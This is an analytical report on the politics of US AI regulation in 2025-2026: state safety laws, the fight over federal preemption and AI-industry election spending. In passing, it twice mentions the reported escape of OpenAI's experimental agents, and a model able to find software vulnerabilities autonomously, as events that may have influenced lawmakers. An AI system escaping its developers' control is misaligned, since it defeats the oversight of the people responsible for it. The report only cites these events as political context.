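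The safety coalition got much more of what it wanted on audits in Illinois. Precedent may have helped. By 2026 the companies covered by the law already had to publish safety plans in California, so a similar duty in Illinois would add little to their workload, and legislators could add audits without having to win the earlier arguments again. A shortage of money on the other side can hardly be the reason, since the law covers the same rich companies.

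Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict the release of its Mythos model may also have helped. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and even the White House briefly considered reviewing such models before release. The escape of OpenAI's experimental agents is a less likely cause because it became public in July, and CSIS's analysis, which runs only to June, already describes the Illinois bill as approved.

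CSIS doesn't trace who lobbied for or against the audits, so the case is better evidence of what a state can pass than of whose influence got it passed. It is also evidence against a simple theory that industry money makes independent audits impossible. Opponents still have until 2028 to repeal the requirement or persuade Congress to override it.

### Colorado's broader law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination and other harms to consumers, so its support came more from consumer groups and unions than from the safety coalition. It required developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable steps to prevent these harms and to assess their systems' effects. It also placed duties on companies that used such systems to make important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or schools. Governor Jared Polis, a former internet entrepreneur, signed it but sympathised with the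 industry's complaints. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session, so he put it on the agenda of a special session that August.

Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law*, interviewed two Colorado Sun reporters who had covered the session. Taylor Dolven counted 127 groups that had paid lobbyists to work on the issue, many of them from technology and healthcare. They included Google, Amazon, Verizon, PayPal, Salesforce, Airbnb and local chambers of commerce. Her colleague Jesse Paul found the number of lobbyists unremarkable for a major bill, but was more struck by how many industries they came from and how little they agreed.

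The Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, who had written the original law, proposed a bill to remove some reporting duties and change how developers and users shared responsibility. Smaller technology companies, and apparently the governor's office, supported a rival bill that would have removed many of the rules and relied on existing consumer and anti-discrimination laws.

Consumer groups, unions and the smaller companies seemed to reach a deal based on Rodriguez's bill. Large technology companies complained that they had been left out, and the deal soon collapsed. Liability was a major obstacle. Technology companies came to prefer the original law to Rodriguez's changes, if it started later. Rodriguez also came to support a delay after realising that he didn't fully understand how state agencies used AI. The legislature moved the law's starting date from February to June 2026.

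The cohesion account explains the failed deal well. The companies had money, powerful lobbyists and a friendly governor, but they couldn't agree on a replacement, which would have required them to settle who should be liable and which decisions the law should cover. They could agree on a delay because it left those questions open. A loose alliance may therefore be able to delay a law even when its members can't agree on what the law should say.

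The act was the first broad state law on AI, but its start date was delayed, and in 2026 the legislature repealed and replaced it. Resources and breadth probably both mattered, since so many industries had a reason to keep paying lobbyists after the original vote. The way the act passed may have mattered too. Paul thought companies had a fair complaint that they weren't involved in 2024, whereas Wiener negotiated with TechNet before SB 53 passed. His coalition gave up the audits in those talks, but SB 53 took effect on schedule.

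A California bill suggests that this opposition extended beyond Colorado. In 2024, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed rules against discrimination by AI, and nearly 100 companies from many industries opposed them, according to KQED. The bill failed in the same session in which SB 1047 passed. According to San Francisco Public Press, SB 53 covers only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, so most hospitals, banks and employers had little reason to oppose it. SB 1047 would also have directly covered few companies, but it drew 165 opponents, partly because start-ups and developers of open models feared that its liability rules would apply to them too.

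## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Technology companies could avoid these state-by-state fights through federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state AI laws or bars states from making them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly because faster use of AI would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the association's assumptions.

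In 2025 the industry had allies in the White House and far more money than its opponents, and Republicans held majorities in both chambers of Congress. The industry still failed twice that year to get preemption through Congress.

### The ten-year moratorium

In the summer of 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to use the federal budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. States that enforced them would have lost federal funding (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). The budget bill was attractive because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate.

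On 29 June Cruz agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the moratorium to five years. The new version would also have barred state laws that "disproportionately" burdened AI systems. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) called the compromise worse than the original. Blackburn soon abandoned it, saying that it could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

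That margin exaggerates how many senators had opposed preemption all along. Cruz was still bargaining over details two days earlier, so some of the 99 had probably been ready to accept the provision, but senators gain little by voting for something that has already lost. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, suggests that the "tech right", meaning President Trump's allies from the technology industry, stayed out of the fight once defeat looked likely.

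Many Republicans said they were defending states' right to govern themselves. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, written by a supporter of the moratorium, replied that without a federal rule California would set the standard for everyone, including conservative states.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Cruz said in September that his idea was "not at all dead". In November Trump called for a single federal standard and asked Republicans to put preemption into the defence bill or pass it separately. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so legislators who dislike one clause may not want to vote against the whole bill.

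The Republicans split again. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), which supports preemption, lists three House Republicans who called it federal overreach, along with Senators Blackburn and Josh Hawley. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for preemption, and the text published five days later left it out. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that Cruz and Scalise were probably willing to negotiate, but united their opponents by first asking for preemption without offering serious federal rules in return.

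On 11 December Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered "onerous". An earlier draft had leaked in November, and the White House had held it back after Republicans objected. Trump's adviser David Sacks now promised that the administration would leave child safety laws alone. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), governors and legislators from both parties still objected, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said an executive order "can't block states".

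An executive order directs federal agencies and can't by itself cancel a state law. Agencies were also slow to carry out this one. The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found in May that the Commerce Department's review of state laws and related work at two other agencies had stalled.

The administration may have had more effect by pressuring states. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But businesses had lobbied against the act since 2024, so Colorado might have replaced it anyway.

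Utah is a clearer case. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the leader of the state Senate's Republicans that the bill was "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter did little to hurt Fiefia with Republican voters, who in June chose him over a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%.

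### Why the industry got an order but not a law

The executive order needed only the president's signature. A preemption law normally has to get through at least one committee in each chamber, both full chambers and the president, and opponents need to stop it only once. If a bill has to pass five stages and has an 80% chance at each, its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If supporters make one stage certain, the overall chance rises to 41%. If opponents cut the chance at one stage to 20%, it falls to 8%. Real stages aren't independent, but the example shows why efforts to block a bill usually have more effect than efforts to pass one.

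The budget bill was exempt from the 60-vote rule, so the rule can't explain the defeat in July 2025. The larger problem was disagreement among Republicans. Leicht argues that the tech right had offered Trump expertise, business connections and campaign money, and that he could favor them in return on subjects few voters followed. But they brought no large group of voters, which matters more to members of Congress. As people began to connect AI with jobs and children, supporting the industry became riskier for anyone facing an election. This is consistent with Dwidar's finding that lobbying coalitions had more influence on federal rules that attracted little attention.

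The opponents also had resources other than money. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. State legislators and attorneys general stood to lose some of their own power, and many belonged to the same party as the members of Congress they were lobbying. The defeats are therefore good evidence against the idea that money decides outcomes, but weaker evidence against the resource account, in which public support and allies in office also count as resources.

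They aren't strong evidence for cohesion either. In the study of 98 federal issues, defenders of existing policy usually won, and here the industry's opponents were defending it, since the states' laws survive if Congress does nothing. The same obstacles to changing policy have held back federal safety bills. In autumn 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before release (Fortune, 2026), but it hasn't become law.

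Access to the president also led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

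Whether the accord was a victory for the industry depends on what would have happened without it. In May 2026 the administration had considered requiring government clearance for some new frontier models, and if it would have gone ahead, the companies avoided a stricter rule. If it would have done nothing, safety advocates gained audits they had failed to get in California and New York, though only as a promise. The accord leaves state laws in place, so it didn't give companies the single national standard they wanted.

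Relying on good relations with the White House also has risks for companies, which have little protection if those relations worsen. Anthropic had learned this in June from the export controls on its Fable model. The risk gave developers a reason to want a statute.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress for preemption, in a four-page framework. The head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, said preemption without meaningful guardrails was a handout to large technology companies. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a commentary posted on the safety forum LessWrong, objected that the framework would override state laws on frontier AI and put almost nothing in their place.

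On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more serious offer, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Trahan had joined the effort after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people used them. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and open their records to licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

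Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI so far. He argued that a state has too little expertise to run a complicated auditing system. Under the Illinois law, for example, developers choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to give developers the least trouble. Federal officials could license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest. But Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because courts would probably apply the preemption clause to more than the handful of state laws on catastrophic risk.

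Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders, went further, arguing that the distinction between developing and using a model would disappear in practice. If a state forbids chatbots to explain how to make a bioweapon, a company complies mainly by changing how it trains the model, so its lawyers could argue that the rule regulates development. The signatories also feared that the threat of a long lawsuit would discourage state attorneys general with small budgets, even if companies lost in court. Trahan's office accepted that the draft would reach beyond frontier safety, to a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on labelling AI content.

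The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. As a single bill, it might have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a much narrower preemption clause. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. They would keep their laws on child protection, companies that use AI and business in general. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to hire an independent body to assess their safety measures continuously.

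The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model for 90 days at a time if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could challenge the order at a hearing where the government would have to justify it. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which would protect companies against some improvised bans.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in return |
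|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, June 2025 | Most laws specific to AI, for ten years and later five | Almost none |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating how developers build models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk, with no end date | Safety plans, incident reports, yearly audits, continuous assessment of the largest developers, emergency suspensions |
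| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | As in July, with wider incident reporting and checks on AI systems that help build new ones |

### Broad or cohesive?

Transformer described the alliance that defeated preemption in 2025 as a mixture of child safety groups, AI safety advocates, left-wingers such as Senator Bernie Sanders and figures from Trump's own movement such as Steve Bannon. They disagree on most other issues and had different reasons for opposing preemption. Blackburn wanted to protect children and musicians, several House Republicans wanted to protect states' rights, and safety advocates wanted to protect laws on catastrophic risk.

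Their responses to the June 2026 draft show how they worked together. On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to drop the preemption clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that Massachusetts campaign groups wrote to Trahan a day later. Demand Progress' letter followed on 18 June with nearly 140 signatories, including large unions, parents' groups, civil rights organisations, songwriters, environmentalists and opponents of human trafficking.

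The three letters were sent within three days, which suggests some planning, although the groups were also reacting to the same draft. A few people and organisations connect the letters. Common Cause signed the national letter, and its Massachusetts branch signed the one to Trahan. Monique Priestley, a Democratic legislator from Vermont, signed the Demand Progress letter and leads a task force on state AI policy with Fiefia, who signed the legislators' letter. Economic Security California Action, which sponsored both of Scott Wiener's AI bills, also signed the Demand Progress letter.

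No organisation seems to have run the whole campaign. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Future of Life Institute, three of the best-known groups in the safety coalition, didn't sign the Demand Progress letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned separately but used its partners' arguments. Any of the unions could have used the title of its briefing, *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026). This pattern would count as weak coordination in the advocacy coalition framework.

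A list of signatories doesn't show how closely they worked together. But even if each of the roughly 140 signatories worked closely with five others, the network's density would be only about 0.04, meaning that about 4% of possible pairs would be linked.

The alliance did show cohesion when its members refused offers that might have divided them. In December 2025, preemption might have come with federal protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower groups wanted that protection, but in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) they refused to accept preemption in exchange, because protecting people who report violations is much less useful if there are few AI laws to violate. Sacks' promise to exempt child safety laws from preemption didn't win over the child safety groups either.

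Under Coleman's theory, this loyalty would come from close ties, which give members more to lose by betraying one another. A simpler explanation is that each group disliked the offer on its own merits and expected to win without it. The alliance looks broad, loosely connected and reliable while it opposed something that threatened all its members. In the terms of the study of 98 issues, it was a side, meaning people who want the same outcome, and only parts of it were an advocacy coalition.

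The industry side wasn't especially cohesive either. Two large software and technology associations backed the June draft, but CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill. The accelerationist group Alliance for the Future, in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*, supported a "targeted, temporary" override of certain state laws, which was much narrower than the original moratorium.

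### Could the alliance make a deal?

Leicht warned in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* (October 2025) that such an alliance was weak. Leicht argued that unions and child safety groups would readily oppose a ten-year moratorium because it blocked the laws each of them favoured, but that they had no reason to fight for rules on frontier AI and might let Congress cut those rules from a larger bill to save their own.

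Leicht therefore wanted safety advocates to bargain with the accelerationists while both still had influence. The advocates would accept preemption of a somewhat wider set of state laws in exchange for strong federal rules on frontier AI. Second Thoughts' *A Coalition For The Future* recounts that attendees at The Curve, an AI conference, debated a similar "grand bargain". He expected the midterm elections to make such a deal harder, because louder arguments about jobs and children would crowd out frontier safety.

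The reaction to the June draft seemed to prove him right. In *The Flood*, Leicht complained that Americans for Responsible Innovation had run advertisements against Trahan that ignored what the draft would do for safety, including one that ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He wrote that most members of the alliance would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow safety rules. He also feared that other politicians would see how the group had treated Trahan and avoid proposing compromises. Leicht liked the draft but admitted it was unlikely to pass in any case.

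Those who preferred to wait expected their bargaining position to improve. Transformer had argued in December 2025 that AI was becoming less popular, so the industry would have to offer more at each attempt. Some supporters of preemption also thought that delay made it harder to achieve. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said in May 2026 that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets", because states keep passing different laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

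A hypothetical example shows why waiting can be reasonable. Suppose a safety group values the existing state laws at 3, a federal law that replaces them at 5, and a stronger federal law that leaves them in place at 9. If the weaker bill has a 30% chance of passing, backing it is worth 3 + 0.3 × (5 − 3) = 3.6. If the stronger bill's chance is *p*, waiting for it is worth 3 + 6*p*, which is higher whenever *p* is above 10%. The group can take a chance on the stronger bill because the state laws remain if it fails. But this calculation ignores the harm delay could do, and someone who expects dangerous systems within a year or two might prefer a weak law now.

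So far the redrafting supports those who waited. Between June and July the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause to three areas. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters credited advice from researchers, experts and civil society advocates. OpenAI's agents probably escaped too late to explain the change, since another sponsor said at the bill's introduction that the escape had happened that week. But the sponsors had published the June draft to invite criticism, so they may always have expected to make some concessions.

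Although other terms improved in July, the preemption clause lost its three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that state rules would lapse at once while a market for federal auditors would take years to develop, and that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. Even so, the group's tone was much friendlier than in June. Bullock had predicted that most safety advocates would support or tolerate a bill that replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk. The group's response suggests that he was at least partly right, and that the alliance might have split if the sponsors had met the remaining objections.

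The November outline moved much closer to the alliance's position. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep or pass stricter laws than the federal one. For example, if federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could shorten the deadline to 24 hours but couldn't extend it to 15 days. This is very close to what the Demand Progress letter had asked for in June, so the alliance's preference attainment was high.

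The outline also strengthened the rules on frontier AI, which Leicht had feared the election would push aside. It is less clear how much of this was due to the alliance. The election made Trahan less dependent on Republican votes in the House, so she might have changed the bill without any letters or advertisements.

The redrafting weakens Leicht's claim that the alliance had no common proposal. But the alliance's members can easily support a federal floor because none of them has to give up a state law, so their support doesn't show that they could agree on a trade. The industry may also see little reason to accept these terms, since companies would still face different rules in different states. Leicht's worry about frightening off other politicians is also unresolved. All four House members who had supported the June draft co-sponsored the July bill, so the advertisements didn't drive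 them away. But LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only those four and the two authors as sponsors, so the improved terms had not attracted new sponsors.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had still not passed a preemption law or a general law on frontier AI. Eleven bills containing most of the June draft had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act was with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), he had not endorsed Trahan's changes by late November, and she had not published the full text.

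Any bill not enacted before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate there. They will also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. A law with a federal floor would therefore need some Republican support and probably some industry acceptance, even though its terms are now better for the safety coalition.

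The two sides are closer on the content of a federal law than on preemption. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that companies wanted consistent rules, not "preemption for its own sake" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia said that Congress should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session. Much of it would conflict with the July version of the FRONTIER Act, but Trahan's November outline would let Utah enforce any part stricter than the federal law.

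## Election spending in 2026

Two rival networks of AI donors spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 election, whose winners will vote on preemption in 2027. Both relied on super PACs, which may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules that override state laws. The other, Public First, wants stricter rules and opposes preemption.

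### The networks and their donors

The Leading the Future network began in August 2025. Its main committee passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic contests, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Working in both parties means the network keeps some allies when the majority changes. Another committee, Building the Future, started running ads in mid-October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to name its donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on federal filings, traces the network's design to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

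Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. These donations make up 93% of the $80.8 million the network's super PACs raised. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) puts the Brockmans' political donations at $50 million, probably because it includes the $25 million the couple also gave to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC.

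Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First. It has a super PAC for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy PAC), one for Republicans (Defending Our Values) and a nonprofit (Public First Action). Scripps News reported in September that the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That $40 million would be double what the company gave in February. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PACs, and five Anthropic employees gave another $2.2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First* (2026).

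Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group on the same side, began in June. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) lists union members, AI safety researchers and progressives among its backers. Its donors include current and former OpenAI employees and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, so it drew money from people inside the industry coalition.

### Why the totals disagree

Leading the Future (2026) told the Federal Election Commission that its main committee had raised $50.3 million in 2025, but it told reporters that it had raised $125 million. NOTUS explains that the larger figure includes affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The affiliated super PACs account for very little of the gap, since Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found only $50.8 million in the filings of all the super PACs combined. The other $74 million must have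 gone to nonprofits or consisted of pledges that donors had not yet paid.

Public First's super PACs have reported raising $12.9 million, some of it from the network's own nonprofit, Public First Action, and spending $23.3 million, according to Citation Needed. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action moved nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June, which would cover most of the difference. The public can't see who gave the nonprofit that money. Anthropic had stipulated that its donation could not be spent on elections, so if Public First kept to that condition, the money came from other donors.

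| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised, including nonprofits | $125m in 2025 | $80m by September 2026 |
| Raised by super PACs, from filings | $80.8m | $12.9m, plus nearly $10m more from its own nonprofit |
| Spent for or against federal candidates, from filings | $37.3m on 50 races | $23.3m on 14 races by late October |
| Total midterm spending in press reports | At least $54m | Over $63m |

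The last row comes from NDTV Profit, which took Public First's figure from the group itself. These totals probably include state contests and issue ads, which can praise a politician without asking for votes. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, a race that federal filings don't cover.

The safety side outspent the industry side only on the broader count. Leading the Future spent more on federal candidates, and the difference is larger without New York's 12th congressional district, where Public First spent more than half of its recorded money. Elsewhere, Leading the Future spent $29.1 million on 49 races and Public First spent $10.1 million on 13, though Public First's figure omits the last days of the campaign.

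Filings also do not show whom the networks paid. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center complained in May that this breaks disclosure rules, but the election commission has too few members to act. Anyone using shared consultants to map ties between campaigns would miss most of this network's ties.

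### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target. According to the filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), Think Big began attacking him on 10 December 2025 and had spent about $1.4 million by the time Public First's side first spent money on him on 17 February 2026. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker (2026), recorded the escalation that followed.

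| Total so far | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | $1.4m | $0 |
| 5 June | $6.3m | $3.5m |
| 17 June | $7.8m | $6.9m |
| 22 June, the day before the vote | $8.1m | $10.8m |
| Final filings | $8.2m | $13.2m |

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the state Assembly, by 35% to 39.1% with 85% of the vote counted (HR NEWS, 2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, finished a distant third.

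NDTV Profit puts Public First's spending for Bores at $15 million, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts spending by all the safety groups at $19 million. The better-funded of the two AI networks clearly lost. But a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million to help Lasher. With the $8 million spent on attacks, that makes about $18 million to stop Bores, compared with $19 million to elect him. Outside money was therefore nearly even, so the race can't show what happens when one side has far more of it.

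Lasher also had endorsements from Governor Kathy Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, which no super PAC could buy at short notice. Most observers expected him to win. In a March poll reported in Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, Bores had 20%, Lasher 19% and Schlossberg 18%, so the contest may have been open then. But Public First Action supplied the poll and had an interest in making its candidate look strong.

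The attacks made Bores, a little-known legislator, nationally famous and let him run as the man the AI industry feared, which may have helped him. If so, some of the $8 million spent on them worked in his favor, and the $13 million from his own side added less than it seems. But the attacks may instead have lost him the four points. The result fits both explanations, and there is no similar race without the ads to compare it with.

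Leading the Future gained little in policy, whether or not its ads decided the election. Lasher promised to regulate AI much as Bores would have, and in his victory speech he told the two companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". If he votes as Bores would have, the network will have had no influence on those votes. Bores's defeat did keep out of Congress someone who had already written an AI law and knew the subject in detail, which could matter when committees draft a bill.

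### Who won in November

In the week of the election, NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future (85%) and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races, including the Senate race in Mississippi, were still too close to call, so its final total is between 41 and 43.

A political group can easily get a high success rate by backing favourites. Suppose 40 of 48 candidates are in safe seats, where the favourite wins 95% of the time, and the other eight are in even contests. The 48 candidates should win 38 + 4 = 42 races without any help. Leading the Future's actual result is about the same. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

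A fairer comparison would leave out the safe seats. There seems to be no complete list of contested seats, but press accounts identify six where it is clear who won and which candidate at least one network backed. Some of the money supporting these candidates was spent on their primaries.

| General election | Leading the Future's candidate | Public First's candidate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | None | Democrat |
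| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | None | Democrat |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (Republican) | None | Democrat |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Scott Singer (Republican) | Democrat |
| Pennsylvania, 7th district | None | Bob Brooks (Democrat) | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th district | None | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Democrat |

Leading the Future won one of its four races, and Public First won two of its three. These numbers are small, and party (last column) explains every result, since each network won when it backed the Democrat and lost when it backed the Republican.

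Some of these seats had looked safe. After the March primaries, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described Buckhout's victory as all but guaranteeing a new ally for the industry, and in April Fox News called Flint's district reliably Republican. The network probably thought it was buying goodwill from candidates who were sure to win, but they lost because of the national swing.

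Primaries are a better test, because the candidates belong to the same party. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists nine candidates the two networks backed in the primaries of 19 May and the Texas runoffs a week later, and all nine won. Several of these contests were lopsided, however. Leading the Future's Senate candidate in Kentucky won by 64% to 28%, and one of Public First's candidates in Texas won by 69% to 31%. A few hundred thousand dollars of advertising can hardly explain margins that large.

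Public First's strongest case for having changed a result is a North Carolina primary, where it spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee against a challenger from her left. NDTV Profit says she won narrowly, but Miller and colleagues say she "sailed to primary victory", in which case the money would have mattered less.

### The Senate race in South Carolina

Of the favourites the industry network backed, it spent the most on Darline Graham, and her defeat was its most embarrassing. She received 46.5% of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Citation Needed puts the network's spending on Graham at $5.2 million, about half of it from Building the Future. Miller and colleagues give $4.8 million, and NDTV Profit gives at least $4.1 million.

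Carson of Public First concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". The timing makes that hard to establish, because Building the Future entered the race in its final weeks, when a seat that Republicans had taken for granted already looked in danger. Donors who step in to help struggling candidates will have a poor record even if their money helps, as will coalitions that form only for the hardest fights. Andrews also campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, so her victory is little evidence of what voters in South Carolina think of rules for frontier AI.

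The result shows the limits of late spending. Five million dollars was not enough to re-elect a Republican senator in a Republican state during a bad year for the party, and far larger sums failed elsewhere. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the group spent $471 million that year. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

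### Does spending provoke spending?

The three networks are examples of counter-mobilisation, because each formed in response to opponents. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune that Leading the Future probably wouldn't exist if Anthropic had not pushed for state AI laws. The founders of Public First and Guardrails Alliance wanted to counter Leading the Future.

Filings from one New York race show that Public First stayed out for two months while Think Big attacked. After Think Big disclosed another $2.1 million of attacks in early June, Public First's side nearly quadrupled its total in under three weeks. All campaigns spend most heavily just before a vote, so part of that rise would have happened anyway. But Think Big added less than $2 million over the same weeks, which suggests that the approaching vote does not fully explain Public First's increase.

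As of June, though, New York was still the only race in the country where the two networks had directly opposed each other. Both backed Kevin Hern, a Republican, for the Senate in Oklahoma, and both ran ads for Donalds in Florida. These choices make sense if each network wants a hearing from candidates they expect to win, but not if its main aim is to counter the other.

Guardrails Alliance was more willing to attack. It spent over $1 million each against Flint in Montana and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future had endorsed. Both lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which cites TechCrunch.

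Leicht argues that opponents can derail a spending campaign with a fraction of its budget, because a large and visible donor attracts suspicion. He recommends that safety donors spread their money over many organisations with different politics, so that no opponent can run against all of them. New York is his main example, but it supports his argument less well once Bloomberg's $10 million is included.

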